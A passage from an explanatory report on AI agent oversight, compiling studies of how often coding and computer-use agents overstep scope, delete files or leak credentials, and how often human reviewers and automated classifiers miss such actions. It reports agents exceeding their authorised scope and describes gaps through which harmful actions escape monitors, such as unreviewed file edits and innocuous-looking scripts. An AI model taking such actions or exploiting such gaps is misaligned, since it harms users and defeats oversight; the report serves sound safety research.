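Agents rarely destroyed or exfiltrated data in this test, but often changed settings or mishandled personal information. The individual figures are rough. For example, Claude Code's 60.0% violation rate for personal data appears to come from 6 violations in 10 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

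The table omits the type with the highest rate in Claude Code (73.3%), acting on a file whose state may have changed since the agent checked it. When people relabelled 50 runs from the benchmark, they agreed with 19 of the 25 violations that the scoring program had found. Qu and colleagues traced the disagreements to this type, so its rate may reflect the scoring more than the agents' behaviour.

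The zeros are unreliable too, because the scoring program can miss a harmful action that leaves no trace in the places it monitors, such as sending data to a remote service. In *SNARE*, which also uses a list of 24 types, every type of violation occurred at least once in every product.

In the tests by Ji and colleagues, how often agents exceeded the scope depended heavily on the system they controlled. They did so in 14.4% of runs involving issues and other work items, 37.6% for software dependencies, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, although the last figure is based on few tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute the jump to shared mechanisms. Deleting a branch changes one object, but an agent that edits a routing or alerting rule to fix one service can change how others behave. A category such as "configuration change" could therefore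 combine actions with very different agent error rates.

An agent can complete a task successfully and still mishandle data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees or answering a customer about a late delivery. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model. A separate model graded each run against fixed criteria for correctness and safe data handling.

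An agent's success rate is a poor guide to how often it leaks data. Across both institutes, 387 runs met every correctness criterion, but 198 of those (51%) failed at least one safety criterion. In one task, agents had to copy software build settings containing passwords and other secrets from a private repository to a public one. Two of the three models met all the correctness criteria on this task, but none handled the data safely in more than 10% of runs.

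The results also varied by task. In Singapore's environment, the safest model met every safety criterion in all 60 runs of the tasks Singapore designed, but in only 33 of 55 runs of the tasks Korea designed. An average over all 12 tasks would therefore depend heavily on how many of each kind were included. The failures also vary in severity, since the criteria cover both unnecessarily accessing a record and publishing a password.

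Agents that operate a desktop through its graphical interface have some of the highest rates of harmful actions. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless but following it can cause harm. For example, the agent may have to forward a document that contains confidential passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks, and most of the other systems did so in more than 90%.

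Those rates count a task as harmful if the agent caused harm in at least one of three attempts. A rate of 73.0% therefore means that between 24% and 73% of individual attempts caused harm, depending on how often each task went wrong. The rates are still useful for comparing types of harm. Claude 4.5 Opus caused harm in 57.8% of tasks with fake login pages and 44.0% of those with malicious pop-ups. It averaged 40.4% for harms arising from its own work, including data exfiltration, malware, sabotage and fraud.

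Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for harmless instructions that lead agents to cause harm. Their system, AutoElicit, starts with an ordinary task, uses a language model to suggest a plausible harm, and makes a small change to the instruction. It then runs the agent and revises the instruction based on the result, while keeping it realistic and harmless in intent. In one case, a user asked for an account with restricted access to a server, and the agent enabled password logins for the whole system.

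The search eventually led Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm from up to 72.5% of the starting points in one group of tasks. This is the success rate of a repeated search, so it can't be used as a propensity in the formula. But the result shows that harmless instructions can lead to severe actions, including some that a fixed set of scenarios might miss. Jones and colleagues also exclude ordinary slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". In an estimate of expected harm, these slips count as harmful proposals if the user would lose something.

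### What agents do in ordinary use

The best evidence about exposure comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which sampled tool calls at random. Claude examined each call in context and scored its risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores.

Most groups had low risk scores. The riskier ones included disguised backdoors for stealing access keys (6.0), moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8), retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) and deploying fixes to live web applications (3.6). Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations rather than real work. The method excludes groups with too few calls or customers, so some rare and dangerous uses won't appear.

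The study's estimate that 0.8% of calls were irreversible doesn't quite measure exposure, because it includes authorised actions, such as an email the user wanted to send to a customer, and leaves out occasions when the agent could have done something irreversible but didn't. It still gives an upper limit. If Claude classified the calls correctly, at most 80 in 10,000 were both irreversible and harmful. The running example has 20 such proposals in 10,000 actions, counting deletions and exfiltrations. At Anthropic's rate, that would make a quarter of all irreversible actions harmful, which is probably far too pessimistic for ordinary use.

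Most of the benchmarks above involve software work. The sampled calls outside software came from fields such as customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each making up no more than a few per cent of the total. An organisation that uses agents in one of these fields could have a very different mix of actions from a software company.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 real coding sessions. Overreach on the agent's own initiative accounts for 10.20%, and errors in operating the computer, such as wrong paths or malformed commands, for 2.87%. These figures seem to be shares of the failures found, not of all sessions. Agents often overreached by editing code when the developer had only asked a question, or by adding infrastructure that nobody had requested. A developer can usually undo such changes, so the most common kinds of overreach in real use may be among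 the least severe.

### Which categories have usable rates

None of these studies measures exposure and propensity for the same category under the same conditions. Propensities are available for wrong targets, excessive scope, configuration changes, excessive cleanup, credential collection and mishandling of personal data. These can serve as ranges if the product and the wording of requests resemble those in the test. The tested models, which include Claude 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, have successors, so current agents may behave differently.

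Rates of exfiltration, persistent installation and gaining privileges are close to zero in one benchmark and above zero in another, and neither gives a reliable number. Real sessions show that unrequested code edits are common among failures, but not how often agents make them when they have the chance. Anthropic's sample shows that people use agents for financial trades, medical records and laboratory equipment, but none of the tests measures how likely agents are to attempt harmful actions in these areas.

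An organisation can often measure the missing exposure itself. Suppose its logs show that in 40 of 1,000 tasks the agent could read a file of credentials that it didn't need. The four products in the table collected credentials in 9.3% to 26.7% of the relevant runs. At those rates, the agent would make a harmful proposal in about 4 to 11 of the 40 tasks. The count of 40 has to include tasks in which the agent left the file alone, which a list of past incidents would omit.

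## Which harmful actions do human reviewers miss?

Reviewer A in the running example misses 10% of overt, recoverable actions and 60% of quiet exfiltrations, but those rates are invented. Real reviewers could instead catch severe actions more often than mild ones.

Two sources give human miss rates by type of action: a browser game about a coding agent and an experiment with a simulated personal assistant. Their results differ on whether people are especially bad at protecting private data, most likely because the game showed people commands, while the experiment described what each action would do.

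### A browser game about approving commands

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but the miss rate depended on the type of command.

| Category | Example | Miss rate |
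|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Erasing the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Persistent changes | Planting a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration or code execution | Sending data to an unknown service | 33.4% |
| Scope violations | Reading a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players most often missed the threat `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. A command that starts with `npm run` launches a script defined in the project's own files, so its name reveals little about what it does. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside server. Players missed the game's three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for all other exfiltration attacks.

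These two groups appear to make up the whole exfiltration category. If so, about a fifth of the exfiltration threats that players saw had a familiar script name. In a workplace where half of such threats had one, the same players would miss about 40% of them instead of 33.4%, so even this category is too broad for a single miss rate.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time, but refused the malicious `npm run analyze` only 35.3% of the time. `rm -rf dist/` resembles a well-known command for wiping a disk, while the malicious script looks like routine work. Part of the players' success with destructive commands may come from refusing anything that resembles one.

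The category miss rates also include the roughly 7% of players who approved every prompt and so weren't really reviewing. If they made 7% of the decisions, they account for more than half of the misses on obviously destructive commands. The other players would have missed about 5% of those commands and 30% of scope violations, which makes the miss rate for scope violations six times as high instead of three.

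The game is a poor guide to how many harmful actions a working developer would miss. About 34% of its commands were threats, far more than a developer should see at work. Players volunteered, knew they were looking for threats, and learned of each mistake immediately because the game made them wait a couple of seconds. These conditions probably made them more alert than a developer at work, though the time pressure may have had the opposite effect.

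Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For example, 45.9% of players approved a command that displays the user's shell settings file. The game counts approval as a miss because many developers keep passwords or access keys in that file, but approving the command is reasonable for a developer who doesn't.

### One dangerous command per session

In Anthropic's study, which came closer to ordinary work, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 refused it, which gives the 86.4% miss rate quoted earlier. With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved that figure by more than about two percentage points.

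A bigger concern is that the paid testers may have been less careful than developers, because they had no files of their own at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison between the testers and auto mode's classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It used the study to support making auto mode the default.

Anthropic's study shows that people can miss even obvious dangers if they have stopped reading. The testers missed 86.4% of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, while players of the game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. Anthropic gives no breakdown by type of command, so the study can't show whether the testers missed exfiltration more often than deletion.

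A simple model helps explain how the two results fit together. Suppose that a reviewer reads a share *a* of the prompts carefully and recognises a share *c* of the harmful actions among those. Then

miss rate = 1 − *a* × *c*

Suppose *c*, the chance that a reviewer who reads a prompt catches the harmful action, is 95% for an overt action and 50% for a quiet one. A reviewer who reads 95% of the prompts then misses about 10% of the overt actions and 53% of the quiet ones. A reviewer who reads 15% of the prompts misses about 86% and 93%. The type of action makes little difference when reviewers read few prompts, because they miss most actions of both types.

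### Everyday actions in plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. Every prompt described the action in plain words, such as "Read your private messages".

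Yan compared three ways of asking for permission. One group approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group decided only on ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), then decided on the actions that their rules left open. For each overreaching action, the table gives the share of prompts that participants approved.

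| Action | Asked about everything (34 people) | Asked about flagged actions (44 people) | Asked under their own rules (23 to 31 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
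| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The first two groups saw all seven prompts, so their answers can be combined. They approved 39.1% of the requests to read private data, 39.7% of the purchases and 35.9% of the deletions. These rates are too close to tell apart with so few people. In the first group alone, for instance, a measured rate of 35.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 52%.

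The game's players missed exfiltration and credential reading about three times as often as obvious destruction, but there is no such gap here. One plausible reason is the wording of the prompts. The effect is as clear from "Read your private messages" as from "permanently delete", while a developer has to work out what a command will do. The actions also differ, since letting your own assistant read a bank statement is much less serious than having the statement sent to a stranger.

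Participants most often approved the unnecessary call to the airport, which was also the mildest action. Without it, the first group's approval rate falls from 40.3% to 32.4%. If the other six actions are all more harmful, the call's high approval rate makes the covariance between miss rate and severity negative, as with reviewer C in the earlier example.

These approval rates are probably higher than the true miss rates, because someone who agrees to "Add $12 travel insurance" may want the insurance. Approvals that contradict a participant's earlier instructions are a better measure of mistakes. Before the simulated day began, participants said what an assistant should do in similar situations. In the third group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for a kind of action they had said the assistant should never take. Some of them may still have changed their minds deliberately.

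The third group approved the most overreach, even though its members had set the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Their rates in the table partly depend on who received a prompt, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't get one. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the assistant read the private messages of 54% of the group when all 35 members are counted, including the ten who had forbidden any access to private data.

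Yan can't say why this group approved more. People who had set rules may have felt that they had already taken precautions. The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or data at risk. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in that group.

### Conspicuousness and severity

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied how conspicuous the defects in an agent's code were. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect that passed the check. In one billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting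 them from the customer's balance.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, although the study required them to pass the check before moving on. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases, a miss rate of 61%. In 79% of the unresolved cases, they still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, so laziness doesn't explain most of these failures. But they often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to reveal the defect. They produced evidence that could reveal it in 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30 of them. Someone testing the billing code, for example, had to think of testing a charge with a refund of the same amount, which should leave a balance of zero.

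Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The people in Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each permission decision. The tasks are very different, but a reviewer who spends eight seconds can catch only what is visible in the prompt.

Other research on agents that operate a web browser found similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants asked an agent to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. The answer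 depended on this estimate, which was a small part of the agent's long record of its work.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also took the longest with the list. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the types of summary. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

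For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new interface were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old interface.

These experiments help explain why reviewers can miss a severe action, although none measured severity, and defective code and wrong answers aren't harmful proposals in themselves. People catch an error when something on the screen signals it, and a severe error may be no easier to see than a minor one.

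Permission prompts for commands often give no such signal, as with the `python3 setup.py` prompt described earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, and never noticed it in 8%. The unnoticed cases typically involved silent theft of credentials. The true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher, because people can't report harm they don't know about. Quiet exfiltration is therefore likely to be missing from an organisation's incident log as well.

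But reviewers can also pay more attention when an action is severe. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people said they checked an AI's work more carefully when the stakes were high. One participant in the experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort. If reviewers generally behave this way, they should do better on severe actions than on mild ones, as long as they can tell them apart. The game's obviously destructive commands are both severe and easy to recognise.

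### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single action. As noted earlier, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants working on live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants' success at stopping a problematic action once it was visible didn't improve as much.

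Reviewing plans may reduce expected harm mainly by preventing the agent from proposing harmful actions, which lowers the agent error rate. Also including this improvement in the reviewer's miss rate would count it twice. Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

Supervising individual actions can also help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied manipulative website designs, such as those that steer people into accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the work unfinished. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed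 actions because the screen changed quickly.

### Rare threats

The testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command each, while about a third of the commands in the game were threats. This may partly explain why the testers missed a much larger share. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching images for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare.

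Even an attentive reviewer has a reason to become more lenient when threats are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer finds 60% of harmful commands and 10% of harmless ones suspicious. If 34% of all commands are harmful, as in the game, then about 76% of the suspicious ones are harmful, and blocking them makes sense. If only 1% of all commands are harmful, then only about 6% of the suspicious ones are, so a reviewer who blocks them is usually wrong and may learn to let them through.

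The evidence from agents is only suggestive. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have restored their trust in the agent, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

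Yan's results show no such effect. Overreaching actions made up 39% of the prompts in the first group and 70% in the second, yet the second group approved slightly more of them. Both proportions are much higher than anyone should expect in ordinary use. The second group also knew that a model had filtered the actions. None of these experiments changed only the frequency of harmful actions, so the size of the effect for permission prompts is still unknown.

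Feedback also affects miss rates. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. A developer who approves a quiet exfiltration may never find out about it, so miss rates may be lower in tests that give feedback, including the game, than in ordinary work.

### Fatigue and the cost of extra prompts

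In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share they blocked fell by more than two thirds, but the miss rate rose only from about 83% to 95% because testers were already missing most of these commands. Expected harm per harmful proposal would therefore rise by only about 14% if the mix of harmful proposals and their severities stayed the same.

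In the game, players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end. Fatigue may also explain this decline, or players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before the time ran out.

If a reviewer's attention runs down, each prompt makes them a little worse at reviewing all the later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 coding-agent actions. A program scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to a simulated human reviewer, who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of prompts. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with every prompt, until it reaches 20%.

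If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 prompts, sending all 125 actions for review lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64%, the best share at that capacity, lets 42% through. The program then approves some dangerous actions by itself, but the reviewer is less tired and catches more of the rest. With a capacity of 50 prompts, the best share is 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions get through.

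The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so, as Turan acknowledges, it isn't evidence about real people. It also assumes that they begin with a perfect record, which is far from Anthropic's 17%.

The same argument works with Anthropic's figures. Suppose that a session has 100 prompts, with the harmful ones spread evenly, and that the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful ones in the first half and 5% in the second, for an average of 11%. If a rule allows half of the actions to run without a prompt, the reviewer sees only 50 prompts and catches 17% of the harmful ones among them. The overall miss rate will be lower than before as long as the rule lets fewer than about 35% of all harmful actions run unreviewed.

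That calculation counts missed actions without weighting them by severity. If the rule covers the commands that run a project's own scripts, it could let through the most severe actions, and the expected harm could rise while the miss rate fell. Many real rules are this broad. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules for general-purpose interpreters such as Python.

### How far can the averages mislead?

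A short calculation shows how much the differences between categories could matter. As explained earlier, the severity-weighted miss rate is the share of the total proposed harm that gets past the reviewer. The shortcut uses the mean miss rate instead, so

true harm ÷ shortcut = severity-weighted miss rate ÷ mean miss rate

The severity-weighted miss rate is an average of the category miss rates, so it must lie between the lowest (11.7%) and the highest (35.0%). If the game's four categories were equally common, the mean miss rate would be 26.0%, and the true harm would be between 0.45 (11.7 ÷ 26.0) and 1.35 (35.0 ÷ 26.0) times the shortcut estimate, whatever the severities.

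The shortcut can overstate or understate the true harm. If each obviously destructive command has a severity of 100 and every other threat has a severity of 10, the true harm is 0.62 times the shortcut's estimate. If exfiltration has the severity of 100 instead, the true harm is 1.20 times the estimate. For reviewer A, it was 3.4 times the estimate. The game's broad categories don't support an error that large. Finer categories could produce a bigger one, since players missed one type of script more than half the time.

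The possible underestimate is smaller still when reviewers miss nearly everything. Suppose a reviewer with the testers' miss rate of 86.4% checks the 100 harmful proposals in the running example, which would do 2,830 units of harm without review. The shortcut gives 2,445 units. The true figure can't be more than 2,830, which is only 16% higher. It could also be much lower, such as 400 units if the reviewer caught all five exfiltrations and its other catches were all irreversible deletions.

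This also means that the game's ratios between miss rates don't carry over directly to a less attentive reviewer. Players missed scope violations three times as often as obvious destruction, but tripling the testers' 86.4% miss rate would give more than 100%. Scaling the catch rates instead is more sensible. The players caught 88.3% of obviously destructive commands, and the testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones. If inattention reduces every catch rate in the same proportion, the testers would catch about 10% of exfiltrations and scope violations. Their miss rates would range from about 86% to 90%, compared with 12% to 35% in the game.

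## Which harmful actions do automated reviewers miss?

Some harmful actions never reach an automated reviewer, and the reviewer can misjudge what a command will do or what the user has authorised. People who approve one prompt after another tend to stop reading them, but automated reviewers don't have this problem. In the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted.

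### How auto mode and Auto-review judge an action

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage reviews the same input and reasons before deciding.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It leaves out the tool results mainly because they may contain planted instructions.

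Codex's Auto-review judges requests to leave the sandbox based on what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort when Trębacz and colleagues described it in April 2026.

### Miss rates by type of action

Both companies have published miss rates for different kinds of harmful action.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Miss rate |
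|---|---|---|
| Auto mode at launch | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode at launch | 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | The same, plus injections that delete or tamper with data | 9.8% |

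These figures can't show which product is safer, because each company wrote its own tests. The 17% is also imprecise because it represents only about nine missed actions. The true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Most of auto mode's misses come from the second stage. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the exfiltration attempts, but it flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The second stage reduced these false blocks to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through.

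For an agent that makes 100 overeager proposals in 10,000 actions, using the first stage alone would stop about ten more of them. It would also block about 800 more harmless actions, or 77 for each additional overeager proposal stopped. That would not be worthwhile for mild errors, but it might be for a category of very severe ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

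This may explain why auto mode missed a smaller share of exfiltration attempts. A request to tidy something up can look like permission to delete it, but few ordinary requests look like permission to send secrets to a stranger. By contrast, the players in the browser game missed a larger share of exfiltration attempts.

The difference matters for expected harm. Suppose auto mode reviews the 100 harmful proposals in the running example and misses 17% of the overt errors and deletions but 5.7% of the exfiltrations. It then misses 16.4 proposals on average, and multiplying that by the mean severity gives 465 units of harm. The true figure is 255, because the classifier is best at catching the most severe category. This calculation assumes that the gap between the two miss rates comes from the type of action, but it could instead come from the difference between real and synthetic cases.

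Auto-review's results suggest a larger overestimate. Adding deletion and tampering raised its miss rate on injections from 0.7% to 9.8%. If those two categories made up two fifths of the cases, the reviewer must have missed about 23% of the actions in them. But Trębacz and colleagues say it allowed these actions mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

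Suppose that, of 100 harmful proposals, 90 have a severity of 100 and ten have a severity of 1. The reviewer misses nine of the mild ones and, on average, 0.8 of the severe ones, so its miss rate is 9.8%. The shortcut gives 883 units of harm, about ten times the true figure of 89. Severe misses still account for 80 of those 89 units. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the real misses were severe, and the harm estimate depends largely on that number.

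Both products have changed since these tests. Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It has also put exfiltration in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve, so mistakes about consent should matter less for exfiltration.

The AI safety startup Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic hasn't published the new rates by type of action.

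### Actions that never reach the reviewer

Auto mode performed far worse in an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files ("artifacts"). In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel a job for a particular ticket in a queue that also holds similarly named jobs. A fixed rule based on the ticket, the owner and the environment determines which jobs the agent may cancel.

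Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted these tasks in auto mode, in isolated containers with mock command-line tools. It proposed 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them harmful. The table separates harmful actions that ran without review from those the classifier approved.

| Task | Harmful actions | Not reviewed | Reviewed and approved | Overall miss rate | Miss rate when reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
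| Artifact cleanup | 84 | 49 | 29 | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Branch cleanup | 22 | 0 | 17 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Service restart | 4 | 0 | 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Job cancellation | 32 | 2 | 15 | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| All | 142 | 51 | 64 | 81.0% | 70.3% |

Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier. These were edits to files in the project directory, which auto mode allows because users can normally check and undo them with version control. In the artifact tasks, the agent often couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, so it edited the file where the test environment listed the stored objects. It did this to finish the job, not to avoid review.

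The 92.9% miss rate for artifact cleanup therefore depends on how the test represented storage. In a real cloud storage service, removing an entry from a local list wouldn't usually delete the object. But Ji and colleagues point out that some organisations manage their infrastructure through files in a project directory, and editing those files could have real consequences.

Sending every edit to the classifier would reduce the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to about 75%, assuming the classifier missed the extra actions at the same rate as the others in each task. The reduction would be small because the classifier had checked and approved most of the missed actions.

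Anthropic's 17% is most comparable to the 70.3% for reviewed actions, and much of the difference is due to the workloads. AmPermBench places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and often describes them vaguely. More than half of the state-changing actions were harmful, which would be very unusual in normal use.

The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's internal traffic. Misses and false blocks were both more common in this test, which suggests that the cases were harder to tell apart. Greater leniency alone should have lowered the false-block rate.

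The classifier missed 88.1% of harmful actions in low-impact environments, such as a development queue, and 74.7% in high-impact ones, such as a production queue. But its false-block rate was also higher in high-impact environments, at 34.8% compared with 9.2%. If harmful actions in high-impact environments did ten times as much damage as those in low-impact ones, the severity-weighted miss rate would be 75.8%. The shortcut would overstate the harm by only about 7%, because the classifier missed most harmful actions in both environments.

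The evidence on *blast radius*, the number of things a request could affect, is weaker. The miss rate was 94.4% when the user named one target and 77.6% for the broadest requests. The classifier may be more likely to flag commands that affect many things. But the confidence intervals overlap, and more of the actions at the broader levels came from artifact tasks. Within job cancellation, the miss rates at the other three levels were 57%, 46% and 58%, with no clear trend.

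Other coverage gaps depend on the product and its settings. In auto mode, the agent can open a credentials file with its file-reading tool without review, although sending the contents elsewhere would normally require review. But auto mode closes one gap found in manual mode, because it ignores broad allow rules, such as those for Python, and sends the commands they cover to the classifier.

In Codex, an agent can delete the user's work inside the sandbox without review. Most of the harmful actions tested in *Shall We Approve?* would therefore never have reached Auto-review, Codex's reviewer, so the paper left it out of its comparison.

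Users can also switch review off. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory so that it could use a temporary one, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Auto-review's miss rate doesn't account for deletions that happen while Auto-review is off.

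### Harm that the command doesn't show

Automated reviewers, like people, can miss the effects of commands such as `npm run analyze`. Caper, the reviewer that *Shall We Approve?* introduced in October 2026, judges a command by what it does when it runs.

Caper takes a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command in a sandbox without network access. It then writes a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted, any credentials it read and the output it produced. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

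In one test, a user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`, a command that also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

The benchmark with safe twins hides the harm in a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 4 of 102 dangerous tasks, and 64 ended in damage. Caper blocked it in 86, and 8 ended in damage. The remaining tasks had neither a block nor damage, so they can't be used to measure misses. Excluding them, and assuming no task was both blocked and damaged, auto mode missed about 94% of the harmful commands and Caper about 9%.

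The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so this is not quite a test of Anthropic's product. But each dangerous command had the same text as its safe counterpart, so any reviewer that relied on the text would struggle to tell them apart.

A second benchmark, SABER, covers eight kinds of harm in 682 tasks. The researchers ran Claude Code with its built-in reviewer and then with Caper instead, keeping the agent and the reviewer's model the same. The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm.

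| Kind of harm | Built-in reviewer | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking information | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| Tampering with code | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| Unauthorised access | 9.5% | 4.1% |
| Outbound network activity | 19.2% | 11.5% |
| Destroying files | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Installing something persistent | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Gaining privileges | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Destroying data | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| All | 14.8% | 10.0% |

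These rates combine the agent's errors with the reviewer's misses, so they aren't miss rates. But the agent was the same in both columns, so the large drop in leaks probably comes from changing the reviewer. The increases in three categories amount to about four tasks at most and could be due to chance.

Caper would help an organisation that mainly fears leaks much more than the overall reduction of a third suggests, but it might not help one that mainly fears losing data.

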